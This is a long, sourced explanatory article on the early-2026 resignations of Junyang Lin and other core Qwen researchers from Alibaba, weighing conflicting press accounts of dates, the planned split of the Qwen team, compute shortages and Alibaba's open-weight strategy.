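# The departure of core Qwen researchers from Alibaba in early 2026

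## Alibaba's Qwen team before 2026

Qwen is a family of AI models that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, has released since 2023. Qwen is also the name of the team that builds the models and of a consumer AI app that Alibaba launched in November 2025. Between January and March 2026 the team lost four researchers: Binyuan Hui, who led its coding models; Bowen Yu, who led post-training; Kaixin Li, who contributed to Qwen3.5 and to the models that interpret images; and Junyang Lin, the technical lead. By then developers were downloading Qwen more than any other openly available family of language models, and the departures drew attention well outside China.

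### What the team builds

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a fairly short program uses to turn an input into an output. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Alibaba publishes them for most Qwen models, so anyone can download a model, run it on their own machines and train it further for their own purposes. The press usually calls such models "open source". In *The ATOM Report*, a study of how widely people use these models, Lambert and Brand (2026) call them "open-weight", which they consider more precise because a developer can publish the weights under any license without disclosing how it made them. In November 2024, for example, Alibaba released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview, a model for step-by-step reasoning, under a permissive license but did not disclose the training data or method. It has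 also kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters and which it released in September 2025 only as a paid service.

Training begins with pre-training, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict each token, or fragment of text, from the ones before it. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Alibaba pre-trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. A model that has only been pre-trained can continue a text plausibly, but it makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions.

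Post-training turns this raw model into something people can use. Engineers train it on examples of requests with good answers, then on reasoning, programming and the use of tools such as a search engine. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can run the model's code and check whether it passes tests.

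All of this training depends on infrastructure engineers, who spread it across thousands of chips, keep those chips supplied with data and restart the work when hardware fails. Reinforcement learning makes their job harder because the system has to run the model to generate attempts and also update it as the scores come in. For most of Qwen's history, a platform group at Alibaba Cloud called PAI handled most of this work and served several research teams at once. In mid-2025 the Qwen team started building its own infrastructure group, according to the Chinese business outlet LatePost, whose reporting appears in English in Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead*.

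### From the DAMO Academy to Tongyi Lab

The team grew out of the DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute. Chang Zhou, one of its researchers, arrived in 2017 with a doctorate from Peking University and from 2020 led M6, a multimodal model (one that handles more than one kind of data, such as text and images), according to a profile by Tech Buzz China (2026).

Junyang Lin, born in 1993, joined the academy in 2019, just after finishing a master's degree in linguistics and applied linguistics at Peking University. City News Service reported that his first degree was in computer science, while Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026) reported that he studied English and moved toward computing only as a graduate student. His early work at Alibaba was practical and included KOBE, a system that wrote personalized product descriptions for the shopping site Taobao. According to the conference biography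 in AI Engineer's *Junyang Lin*, KOBE combined text generation with product attributes, information about the intended reader and outside knowledge.

Yu and Hui followed in 2022, Yu after a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Hui after a master's at Tianjin University. All three came to Alibaba straight from university and helped train the earliest Qwen models. LatePost contrasted Lin, who had made his career inside a Chinese company, with the many prominent figures in the field who hold foreign doctorates. A member of Tongyi Lab, the unit that later housed the team, told the outlet that before the AI boom of 2023 the group had worked in a little-noticed part of Alibaba, with few interruptions and few competing demands on its attention.

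In late 2022 Alibaba moved DAMO's language and vision teams into Alibaba Cloud, its cloud computing business, and formed Tongyi Lab from them. That date comes from Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service whose machine-written article summaries are not always reliable about dates. The summary beside its profile of Lin puts his resignation in both March 2024 and March 2025. The later milestones are better supported. Alibaba introduced its first model in April 2023 as Tongyi Qianwen, the long form of Qwen, and first published weights that August. Qwen2 followed in June 2024, Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and Qwen3 in April 2025. Lambert and Brand consider Qwen2.5 the pivotal release, after which developers began to abandon Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, as the default base for their own models.

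Sources disagree about when Lin took charge. Cheng, in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, an English version of a report by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, wrote that Lin took over the team in 2022 after Chang Zhou had left. But Chang Zhou did not leave Alibaba until 2024, when he went to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tech Buzz China describes him as Qwen's technical lead and counts Qwen2 among the models produced under him. The timeline in Caixin Global's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) has Lin heading the Qwen project from 2022 and Chang Zhou leaving as "former technical head of the large model" two years later. Perhaps Lin ran Qwen day to day while Chang Zhou held a wider technical post above him, which would reconcile most of the accounts, but this is conjecture. It seems fairly clear that Lin had a leading role from the start and no longer shared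 it with Chang Zhou after the autumn of 2024.

In 2025 Alibaba promoted Lin to P10, one of its highest technical ranks. He was 32, and Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head Quits* described him as the company's youngest employee at that level. People close to him told LatePost that he wanted managers to be reasonable and keep their egos small, and that he thought leaders of small teams had failed if they did not recruit people better than themselves.

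### The chain of command in January 2026

Eddie Wu was at the top as chief executive of Alibaba Group. Below him, Jingren Zhou was chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and also ran Tongyi Lab. Lin, the technical lead of Qwen, reported to Jingren Zhou, and TechNode (2026) likewise placed Lin's team in a lab under him. The people under Lin were responsible for particular kinds of model or stages of training. For example, Hui was responsible for coding models and Yu for post-training. Dayiheng Liu led reinforcement learning.

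Qwen was one of several teams in the lab. Others included Tongyi Wanxiang, which made models that generate images and video, and Bailing, which worked on speech. Qwen stood out because it handled so much of model development itself. By early 2026 it had its own pre-training, post-training and infrastructure groups, and it worked on language, multimodal and coding models. Lin therefore had authority over nearly every part of building a model, though he was two levels below Alibaba Group's chief executive.

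### Size and reach

The Qwen team was small relative to its output. Cheng said the core team had slightly more than 100 people and all of Tongyi Lab's model teams together had only a few hundred. ByteDance Seed, which develops ByteDance's models, reportedly had close to 2,000. Since 2023 the Qwen team had released more than 400 open-weight models, ranging from 500 million parameters, small enough to run on a phone, to 235 billion.

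It is hard to establish how many people used Qwen's models because the published download figures conflict. Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026), published in March, reported more than one billion downloads by January 21, 2026, from Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models. Only eight days before that cut-off, China Daily (2026) had published a figure of 700 million from the Qwen team. Growth cannot explain the difference of 300 million, since Lambert and Brand, who take daily readings from Hugging Face, counted 87.5 million Qwen downloads in the whole of December 2025 and 153.6 million in February 2026. Either the two announcements covered different sets of models or the lower number was already out of date.

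Lambert and Brand count 942 million Qwen downloads by March 2026. They track about 1,500 mainstream language models from all developers and filter unexplained spikes out of the older data, which may be why their total is slightly lower than Alibaba's. By their count, Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, with 325.4 million downloads to Llama's 323.7 million, and had nearly twice Llama's total six months later. Qwen accounted for roughly four-fifths of all downloads of Chinese open-weight models.

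Downloads are a weak measure of use, though. Hugging Face counts one whenever a computer requests a model's files. A program that fetches a small model every night for automatic testing adds a download each time, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves it to thousands of customers adds only one. This method of counting favors Qwen, because much of its lead comes from small models. Six versions of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters or fewer drew 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as everything released by six competing developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

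The ranking is different on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models hosted by many companies. In January 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek accounted for 31.1 percent of the text that open-weight models processed there, and Xiaomi for 27.2 percent. The data include only the ten most-used open models each month, so they can leave out a developer whose traffic is spread over many models, as Qwen's probably is. Still, the download figures do not measure share of the market for running AI models.

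Qwen's influence shows more clearly in the models other people built from it. Developers who adapt an open-weight model often publish the result, and Hugging Face tracks which model they started from. In its spring review, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 such derivatives of Qwen, more than those of Google and Meta combined. The figure of 200,000 often cited in the press comes from a looser count that includes every model whose creator tagged it "Qwen". Counts still differed in August 2026, when Alibaba was claiming more than 300,000 derivatives and a Hugging Face report counted 151,448, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of newly published derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Commercial users included Cursor, an American maker of programming software,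 and many Chinese robotics companies that used Qwen's multimodal models as a base.

### Who chose open weights

Alibaba had business reasons for giving the models away. Cheng said early releases brought quick feedback from outside developers, which the team could use in the next round of training. Companies and universities that adopted a free Qwen model sometimes went on to buy related services from Alibaba Cloud. Hugging Face's essay on Chinese developers, *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, likewise treats Alibaba's openness as a strategy for its ecosystem and infrastructure. The revenue from this strategy is hard to measure because cloud computing sales are difficult to trace back to a free download.

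People who worked at Alibaba disagree about who was responsible for its policy of publishing its models. Former members of its model team told 36Kr that in 2023, when the large Chinese technology companies were debating whether to publish their models, Alibaba committed to it early because leaders including Chang Zhou and Lin pushed for it and carried it out. Insiders who spoke to Caixin Global credited Jingren Zhou with defining the strategy and described Lin as a prominent technical leader who did not set it alone. The English version of Caixin Global's account is a machine-written summary, so its exact wording deserves little weight.

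The two accounts may be partly compatible. Researchers can argue for a policy and make it work while the executive above them decides to adopt it, and a company of Alibaba's size is unlikely to have published its main models for three years without approval from someone at Jingren Zhou's level. But judging what Alibaba lost in 2026 depends on who was more responsible for the policy. Jingren Zhou was still running Tongyi Lab when Lin resigned, so if the policy was chiefly his, Alibaba still had the person most responsible for it. The former team members named two people who had pushed for it, and Lin was the second of them to leave.

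## Who resigned and when, January to March 2026

Hui left Alibaba in January, about two months before the other three, who left within days of each other in early March. But most people outside the company heard about all four departures on March 4, when farewells appeared on X, and several news reports described a single walkout in which the others followed Lin.

### Hui's exit in January

The January date comes from a March 4 LatePost report, which Geopolitechs translated. LatePost wrote that Hui had already gone to Meta and that Lin had then taken over the coding models himself. Lin was still sharing job advertisements for the Qwen coding agent in the last week of February. The reported handover makes the January date less likely to be a mistake.

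Three other outlets gave the same month, but there may be only two independent accounts, from LatePost and Reuters. Yicai Global followed LatePost closely, and its article and the Geopolitechs translation shortened Hui's name in the same way, to "Hui Bin" and "Huibin". Caixin Global's sentence about his departure matches, word for word, one in a Reuters report by Pan and Chen from the same day. Pan and Chen did not say where they got the date.

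The confusion began when Hui shared Lin's announcement on X and added, "bye qwen, me too." Based on this post, *Elon Musk Praised Alibaba's LLM. Then Its Leader Quit* (Haider, 2026) named Hui and Kaixin Li as the two who had followed Lin out. *Qwen Core Team Resigns* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) also named them and added Yu. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him*, which relied on 36Kr, named Hui and Li as well.

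In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted 36Kr's list in machine translation. 36Kr wrote that several members had "announced their departure" along with Lin. That would be true of Hui even if he had been at Meta for weeks. But 36Kr added that many young researchers "also resigned on the same day", which implies that Hui had too. These reports give no date for his resignation other than the date of the post. He most likely left in January and announced it only in March.

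### From March 2 to March 7

On the evening of Monday, March 2, Alibaba released four small Qwen3.5 models for devices such as laptops and phones. They had 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, according to Smart stuff's *Lin Junyang, the leader of Alibaba's Qianwen Big Model, has stepped down* (2026), a translated report from the Chinese technology press. Elon Musk praised their "impressive intelligence density" on X, and Lin thanked him. That day Alibaba also retired the name Tongyi Qianwen and put its models and consumer app under the Qwen brand. Lin had not publicly hinted that he was about to leave.

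Lin submitted his resignation on the afternoon of Tuesday, March 3. People familiar with the matter told LatePost that the news spread among a small circle within the team and that one colleague broke down in tears. At 00:11 on Wednesday, Beijing time, Lin posted on X, "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." It was still Tuesday in the United States, so Haider and some other writers date the announcement to March 3.

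Tongyi Lab called an emergency staff meeting for that afternoon. Cheng put the meeting at around noon, but both translations of the original 36Kr report give the time as about 1 p.m. Eddie Wu attended with Jingren Zhou and Fang Jiang, Alibaba's chief people officer, and took questions about the lab's reorganization and its resources. At around 2 p.m. Lin wrote to his WeChat contacts that his Qwen colleagues should carry on as planned. He did not say whether he was coming back.

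Wu accepted Lin's resignation on Thursday, March 5. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) reported that he had formally approved it, and The Decoder, citing the technology publication The Information, reported that he had accepted it. In a second Reuters report, Pan and Chen described a letter to staff that confirmed Lin's departure and announced a task force on foundation models.

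Lin's last day appears to have been Saturday, March 7, the date given in the machine-written timeline beside Caixin Global's profile of him. That timeline also lists his resignation procedures as completed by March 3, two days before Wu approved the resignation. "Submitted" would fit the other reports better than "completed". The Chinese news site DoNews offers some support for March 7. Its index of stories about Lin, *林俊旸*, includes an item with that date describing a farewell to Alibaba, in which he said that this was all he could do for Qwen and encouraged his successors to keep going. The farewell is therefore better established than the end of his employment that day.

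### Yu, Kaixin Li and the different counts

Yu's departure date is uncertain by a day or two. LatePost wrote that he had formally departed "on the same day" as Lin, which could mean the day Lin resigned or the day Lin announced it. Pan and Chen cited LatePost and took it to mean Wednesday, March 4. Caixin Global also gives Wednesday. Only Yicai Global gives March 2. That date looks more like a mistake than separate information, because nearly everything else Yicai reported about Yu's exit is in LatePost's account. Alternatively, Yu may have given notice on one day and formally left on another. Li (2026), in China Daily's *Alibaba committed to AI advancement amid leadership shake up*, wrote only that Yu had announced his departure shortly after Lin.

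LatePost could already name Hao Zhou, a researcher from Google DeepMind, as the person who would take over Yu's work. This suggests that Yu's exit was planned before Lin's post.

Kaixin Li announced his departure in a post on X. He credited Lin with driving a plan for a Qwen base in Singapore and wrote, as Haider quoted him, "Now that he's gone, there's no reason left to stay." This post is the public evidence for his exit, and no outlet reported when he gave notice or stopped work. *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026), from the newsletter Recode China AI, called him "Lin Kaixin", which readers could mistake for the name of a fifth person.

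Press totals differ mainly because some reporters counted only senior executives, while others counted everyone known to have said goodbye. Pan and Chen called Lin the third senior Qwen executive to depart in 2026, counting Hui, Yu and Lin. Yicai Global counted the same three. Hui belongs in that total whether he left in January or March. Reports that name four people add Kaixin Li, who contributed to several models but did not head a group.

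36Kr also reported that younger researchers resigned on the same day, but their number is unknown. Cheng's English version has "several" and the machine translation that Willison quoted has "many", and neither gives names. There is no reliable total for that week's departures.

| Who | Role | Date of exit | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binyuan Hui | Head of coding models | January 2026, day unknown; posted a farewell on March 4 | Good for the month, from LatePost and Reuters, though other reports have him leaving in March |
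| Bowen Yu | Head of post-training | March 3 or 4 | Strong that he left, weaker on the day; Yicai Global has March 2 |
| Kaixin Li | Contributor to Qwen3.5, vision-language and coding models | Posted a farewell on March 4; date of resignation unknown | Good that he was leaving, from his own post |
| Junyang Lin | Technical lead | Resigned March 3, announced it March 4; Wu approved it March 5; last day probably March 7 | Very strong, from his own post and the staff letter, except for the last day |
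| Younger researchers | Not named | Reportedly the same day as Lin | Weak, from 36Kr alone |

*All dates are in Beijing time.*

Smart stuff named four technical leaders who left Alibaba's model teams in 2024 and 2025: Chang Zhou in July 2024; the speech researcher Zhijie Yan in February 2025; Liefeng Bo of the applied vision team in April 2025; and Fei Huang, formerly head of language processing at Tongyi Lab, in December 2025. Recode China AI described the 2026 departures as a third wave. It dated the first to 2022, when the DAMO Academy laid off around 30 percent of its staff, and the second to when Chang Zhou and others left.

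### Whether Lin was pushed out

On March 4, rumors spread that Lin had not left willingly. The most direct support came from a Qwen contributor who had worked with him on the release of the small models. According to Smart stuff, this colleague wrote that he was heartbroken and believed leaving was not Lin's choice. Smart stuff did not report why he believed this.

There is no good evidence that Alibaba dismissed Lin. 36Kr looked into the rumors and confirmed that he had submitted his resignation on March 3, the date LatePost also gave. LatePost added that the decision surprised the company. Alibaba would have had reason to encourage that impression, but several people close to the matter told LatePost that they were surprised too. Lin had also been recruiting for his own team a week earlier, which suggests that he had not long planned to leave.

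For most of March 4 it was unclear whether he would leave. 36Kr reported that he had not yet settled the details with Alibaba and that senior managers were in close contact with him. His post on X mentioned only Qwen, so Smart stuff suggested he might move to another part of the company. Willison, an outside observer, took the chief executive's presence at the staff meeting as a sign that Alibaba understood how serious the resignations were and might still keep some of those who had resigned.

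Lin did not stay. A source told Recode China AI that he was still employed on March 4, but the newsletter said he had little chance of returning after what the head of personnel said at the meeting. She answered, in the newsletter's paraphrase, that Alibaba put no one on a pedestal and would not make exceptions at any cost. Managers may have made Lin offers in private, but the company was not willing to be seen bargaining for him. Wu approved the resignation on March 5.

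The rumors have more support if they mean only that Lin resigned because Alibaba changed his job. LatePost reported that Tongyi Lab's planned reorganization had reduced the range of work Lin managed. An unnamed Alibaba insider similarly told China Daily that the departure stemmed from changes to his responsibilities as Qwen became a priority for the whole group. The insider's account is stronger evidence than the colleague's post because it comes from the company's side, which had little to gain by admitting that its changes led Lin to leave. Lin resigned, apparently in response to a change he had not chosen, and the colleague may have meant only that. Lin's own posts that week gave no reason, and neither he nor Alibaba answered Reuters' questions on March 4.

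### The first reactions

Lin's post had more than 5,000 likes and 700 comments by 4 a.m. in Beijing, less than four hours after it appeared. Most of the comments thanked the team. Yuchen Jin, chief technology officer of the American AI company Hyperbolic Labs, called it the "end of an era". Someone on the Qwen team wrote, "Qwen is nothing without its people", adapting a line that OpenAI's employees had posted in November 2023 after their board dismissed Sam Altman. Some commenters guessed that Musk, who had praised the models on Monday, had hired Lin. Their only evidence was the timing, and Lin later started his own company.

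Outside developers worried mostly about the models. Willison had tried three of the four small ones, found them notably capable for their size, and wrote that it would be a real tragedy if the team disbanded. An investor told 36Kr that Qwen could lose at least six months to a year rebuilding the team if the whole group left. An AI executive at ByteDance valued Lin at $100 million or more. Both estimates were quick guesses from unnamed sources, and the investor's depended on how many people left, which nobody knew.

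Alibaba's shares fell on March 4, as did nearly all Hong Kong stocks. Pan and Chen reported that Alibaba was down 4 percent in afternoon trading, while the market as a whole was down 2.8 percent because of the war in Iran. *Alibaba Group's AI Head, Who Warned Of US-China Tech Gap, Steps Down*, a syndicated agency report carried by NDTV, put the decline at as much as 4.5 percent, which is consistent with the other figure because it refers to the day's low up to that point. At most, Lin's resignation might explain the 1.2 percentage points by which Alibaba trailed the market that afternoon. Even that is uncertain, since individual shares rarely move exactly in line with an index, especially during a broad sell-off.

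## The plan to split the Qwen team and other explanations for the exits

Lin resigned while Tongyi Lab was preparing to divide his team among several managers. This plan is the best supported of the reported reasons for his exit. LatePost described it on March 4, in the report that Geopolitechs translated, and 36Kr did so the same day from its own contacts. Caixin Global cited another source inside the company, and the China Daily insider's account is consistent with these reports. The link between the plan and Lin's decision is still an inference, though a fairly safe one.

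Caixin Global's machine-written summary says instead that Alibaba aimed to "spin off" Qwen, which would normally mean turning it into a separate company. This is probably a translation error, since the Chinese word *chaifen* can mean either splitting up or spinning off, and the other outlets described a split within the lab.

### From one team to several

LatePost called Lin's team vertically integrated, meaning that one manager controlled a model from the first batch of training data to release. Tongyi Lab planned to replace this with a separate team for each function. In Cheng's version of the 36Kr report, the functions included pre-training, post-training, visual understanding and image generation. The lab would then merge Qwen's people with its other teams, such as Tongyi Wanxiang (Wan for short) and Bailing. Everyone would stay inside Tongyi Lab, but Lin would manage fewer of them.

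No outlet reported which part Lin would have kept, and the published accounts leave the planned structure unclear. LatePost listed teams for pre-training and post-training alongside teams for text and multimodal work. But every model goes through pre-training, so a text model would seem to belong to at least two teams.

Qwen3.5, the model family that Alibaba began releasing in mid-February, is a convenient example of what would have changed hands.

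| Work | Before the plan | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Qwen's pre-training group, under Lin | A separate pre-training team |
| Teaching the model to interpret images | Qwen's multimodal researchers, under Lin | A visual understanding team that includes people from elsewhere in the lab |
| Post-training | Yu's group, under Lin | A separate post-training team, which many employees expected Hao Zhou to lead |
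| Qwen-Image, a related model that generates images | Qwen, under Lin | An image generation team, probably merged with Wan |
| Infrastructure | Qwen's own group, alongside the PAI platform group | Alibaba Group to coordinate it |
| Settling disputes between these groups | Lin | Jingren Zhou |

*The last column combines the LatePost and 36Kr accounts. The final row is inferred from the reporting lines.*

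Suppose testers found a version of Qwen3.5 misreading charts. The post-training group could give it extra practice, but if the model had seen few charts in pre-training, the better remedy would be to change the pre-training data and spend more computing time on it. Under the old structure, Lin could order this himself. Under the plan, the heads of pre-training, post-training and visual understanding would have to agree, and if they could not, they would take the matter to Jingren Zhou. But a visual understanding team that served the whole lab could use the same improved data in other models.

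### The arguments for and against integration

Lin had spent about a year arguing for closer integration. LatePost reported that he wanted the people working on pre-training, post-training and infrastructure to communicate more and work more closely together. A person familiar with the matter told 36Kr that since 2025 he had also been trying to bring together researchers working on language, images, video and code, to make training more efficient. According to the summary of Caixin Global's profile, he also wanted Qwen's infrastructure to be more independent of the rest of the company.

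There are good technical reasons for this view. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a model can already do some of the time, because an attempt has to succeed before training can reward it. The model's starting abilities depend on its pre-training, so it helps if the pre-training and reinforcement learning groups plan together. In a model that reads both text and images, many of the same parameters handle both, so training that improves one ability can weaken another. Engineers also often have to adapt the training system when researchers change a model's design.

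More than one Qwen member told 36Kr that Lin's leadership was a main reason the team had achieved so much with fewer resources than its competitors. They were hardly neutral the day after he resigned, but the number of models the team had released supports their view.

Management's case for separate functions is less well documented, since executives' reported remarks were about growth and hiring. One argument is that the lab was paying twice for the same work, because more than one group was building image, speech and robot models, and each needed data, chips and engineers. Specialist teams could also serve every model in the lab. A hundred people can coordinate largely by talking to one another and to a single technical lead, but this gets harder as a team grows.

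Caixin Global described separating pre-training from post-training as the industry trend and named Meta and ByteDance as examples. LatePost likewise reported that ByteDance organized work on its main Doubao models by training stage, and that ByteDance Seed let several teams compete on the same kind of model. But Tencent moved toward integration in 2025 and put both model training and infrastructure under one researcher, Shunyu Yao.

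These comparisons are inconclusive. ByteDance had far more staff than Qwen, so its success is hard to attribute to its structure. Meta is not an encouraging precedent, because developers had been leaving its Llama models for Qwen. LatePost noted that companies usually reorganize their model teams after a clear setback, whereas Alibaba did so when Qwen's reputation and morale were fairly high.

### Overlapping projects and the race with Steven Hoi

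The lab did have a problem with overlapping work, and Lin had contributed to it. The Qwen team once proposed merging with Wan. The proposal failed, for reasons 36Kr did not give, and Qwen then developed Qwen-Image itself. It also built speech models, which were Bailing's specialty, and set up its own infrastructure group. LatePost wrote that Qwen was starting to look like a complete AI lab in itself.

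So Lin and his superiors both saw some value in combining Qwen and Wan, but they seem to have disagreed about the terms. A merger proposed by Qwen would probably have enlarged Lin's team, while the lab's plan would have given parts of it to other managers.

Robotics was another area of overlap. Qwen was working on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements for a robot. Lin co-authored *VLM4VLA*, a January 2026 paper on how vision-language models perform as the basis for such systems. LatePost reported that another Tongyi Lab team was doing similar work, led by Steven Hoi (Zhuhong Xu in Mandarin), a former professor at Singapore Management University.

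Two days later, *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) gave a different explanation for Lin's exit. It cited a source close to the Qwen team who said that Lin had been competing in an internal race with Hoi, whom the article called by his English name. Chinese internet companies sometimes hold such races, giving an important or uncertain project to several teams at once to see which approach works best. Hoi had joined Alibaba in February 2025 to work on multimodal models and agents for consumer products, and moved to Tongyi Lab that September. Both men reported to Jingren Zhou.

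The claim that this race led to Lin's departure comes from that one source. LatePost independently reported that Hoi's team and Lin's were doing similar robotics work, which supports part of the claim, but it did not say that Alibaba set up the overlap as a contest. LatePost used the term "horse race" for ByteDance and attributed Alibaba's overlaps to Qwen's expansion.

The source's account also leaves it unclear why Lin would resign when he appears to have been winning. Hoi's results were reportedly disappointing, while Lin's team had just delivered Qwen3.5. Lin may have resented having to compete at all, or been more concerned about the next rival. The source said that Hao Zhou, who also reported to Jingren Zhou, was about to enter the same system.

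There is somewhat better evidence that Hao Zhou's arrival caused friction. Recode China AI wrote that Lin reportedly did not accept the new arrangement easily, and Qwen staff raised the appointment with Alibaba's executives on March 4. Willison suggested that Alibaba had put Hao Zhou in charge of Qwen, but said he had not confirmed it. 36Kr's reporting does not support this, as its sources expected Hao Zhou to take over post-training, though that would still have removed a large part of Lin's job.

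### The staff meeting of March 4

At the emergency meeting that afternoon, Dayiheng Liu relayed questions from several Qwen members to Wu, Jingren Zhou and Fang Jiang. 36Kr called Liu the reinforcement learning lead, while LatePost, as cited by DoNews, reported that he was running pre-training that month and temporarily overseeing post-training and coding. He may have taken on some of these duties only after Lin and Yu left. He later became head of Qwen's language models, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*.

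Liu and his colleagues asked why the lab was restructuring the team, what Hao Zhou's arrival meant, who would decide the direction of the models and how Alibaba would allocate resources. The executives replied that they were expanding Qwen and that the new structure would need more resources. They denied that internal politics played any part in the changes. Jiang said that bringing in new people would inevitably change the team's formation. She admitted that management had communicated the changes poorly and "may not have handled this properly."

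The executives had no firm answer about Hao Zhou. 36Kr reported that Alibaba was still discussing his exact role and reporting line, although LatePost had already named him as Yu's successor. *A major shakeup of core talent at Alibaba raises the question* (Amelia and Denise, 2026) quotes a leaked remark that managers still had to consider where to place him for the greatest effect. The article is an opinion piece reposted on a cryptocurrency site and does not say where the leaks came from. It also quotes someone at the meeting as saying that 100 people were not enough for what Alibaba wanted to do. That fits the executives' other statements, but the exact wording is uncertain.

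The executives repeatedly called Qwen's foundation model the whole company's top priority and said Alibaba would therefore coordinate model development and infrastructure at group level. This may have been less reassuring than they intended, because more attention from senior management could bring Qwen more money and chips but would also give more managers a say in work that Lin had largely run himself.

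The executives' account is compatible with the reports of a split, because Tongyi Lab could hire more people for Qwen while leaving Lin in charge of fewer people. In describing an "expansion", the executives addressed a fear that Alibaba was cutting back, but many of the staff's questions were about who would be in control.

According to Recode China AI, Jingren Zhou reportedly suggested that he too had been marginalized within Alibaba, even though the new teams were to remain in his lab. He may have meant that decisions about Qwen were moving above him, to Wu. Li (2026) reported in *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM* that Wu's email of March 5 still left Zhou in charge of Tongyi Lab.

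### Computing power and headcount

In some of the sharpest questions at the meeting, employees asked why outside customers, including start-ups building their own models, could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while Qwen's researchers faced limits on computing and hiring. Jingren Zhou acknowledged that the team had long worked under tight constraints. He attributed the difference between internal and external customers to historical factors and said a broader plan was under way, but gave no details. Wu apologized for poor communication about the shortage, according to Recode China AI, and insisted that Qwen had always been his first priority.

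Before the resignations, several Qwen insiders had told 36Kr that limited computing capacity and infrastructure support were slowing their work on new models. Together with the questions at the meeting and the executives' own admissions, those interviews make the shortage about as well established as the reorganization plan. It is less certain how much the shortage contributed to anyone's decision to leave.

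Alibaba had money for data centers. Its capital spending was 123.79 billion yuan in 2025, compared with nearly 150 billion at ByteDance, according to the machine-written summary of Caixin's *In Depth* (2026). According to the same summary, Alibaba used only half of its computing resources over the Lunar New Year because separate units controlled them. If that is right, Qwen's problem was at least partly how Alibaba allocated those resources. Alibaba Cloud had an obvious incentive to prioritize paying customers, though Jingren Zhou did not give this as a reason.

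The Qwen app also competed for chips. Every chatbot conversation uses computing power, and Recode China AI expected Alibaba's push for more users to leave less for research. It also pointed out that if Lin ran only one part of a divided team, his share of the chips would shrink. On this view, the shortage made the reorganization worse for him, because he could lose control of computing power as well as people.

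The gap in headcount was large, although the usual comparison exaggerates it. Caixin counted 1,500 people on Seed, ByteDance's large-model team, while Cheng's figure was nearly 2,000. Qwen had about 100, a fifteenth to a twentieth as many. But Seed covers work that Alibaba divided among several teams, so it is fairer to compare it with the whole of Tongyi Lab. Caixin put the lab at 600 people, which makes Seed two and a half to just over three times as large.

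Lin had worked with a small team and too few chips for years, so the shortage does not explain why he resigned on March 3. He was still advertising for recruits a week earlier, and on March 4 the executives promised more staff and chips.

### Doubts about Qwen3.5

LatePost reported that some Alibaba executives were not fully satisfied with Qwen3.5 when it was released on the eve of the Lunar New Year and called it a "half-finished product." No other outlet seems to have independently confirmed this, and LatePost did not name the executives or say whether they helped plan the reorganization.

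Opinions outside the company depended on what people wanted from the models. Willison, who had admired the small versions, called the whole family exceptional. Recode China AI considered Qwen3.5-Plus ambitious but not the best open model available, and noted that Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai had been challenging Qwen for six months. According to Caixin's summary, Qwen3.5 trailed start-ups' models in programming. The release could reasonably have disappointed an executive who wanted a flagship to sell to businesses, even though it delighted people who run models on their own laptops.

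Lu cited usage figures from OpenRouter as evidence of Qwen's weak position. In the week of February 16 to 22, the leading models there came from MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) and DeepSeek, and none were from Qwen. However, Qwen3.5 had only just come out, so the ranking reflects the use of older Qwen models more than the new one. Lu's other example is slightly stronger evidence. Qwen3.5 had not reached the top ranks among users of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, where Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 consistently led.

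The consumer app may have disappointed executives more than the model did. Recode China AI reported that Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan promoting the app over the Lunar New Year, but Caixin put its daily users during the holiday at 40 million, compared with 145 million for ByteDance's Doubao. LatePost concluded that Qwen had not significantly narrowed the gap. Lin's researchers supplied the models, but it would be hard to blame them for the advertising campaign's results.

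Doubts about Qwen3.5 cannot have started all of these changes, because Alibaba had hired Hao Zhou by January, before it released the model. Poor reviews from executives in February might have made them more determined to reorganize, or made it harder for Lin to object. Recode China AI mentioned another possible source of friction, a January panel at which Lin was pessimistic about China's chances in the AI race. Caixin Global reported that he gave China about a 20 percent chance of producing a world-leading AI company within three to five years. Recode China AI did not think these remarks had directly caused his exit.

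### Giving models away and selling access

Companies usually sell access to a model through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model, and charge by the token. Once Alibaba publishes a model's weights, other cloud companies can offer the same model to the same customers, and large customers can run it themselves. LatePost reported that people inside Alibaba had questioned whether open models were limiting API revenue for this reason, and analysts cited by Yicai Global made a similar point.

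The counterargument is that Alibaba does not need to make money from the models themselves. A source close to Alibaba Cloud told Lu that the company expected models to become basic infrastructure, with little lasting advantage for whoever built them. It would profit by selling the computing power to run them, while free models would make it better known around the world. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, made a similar argument in a lecture at the University of Hong Kong. According to the university, he said that the measure of success in AI was how widely people adopted it, not whose model was best, and that open source was essential to this.

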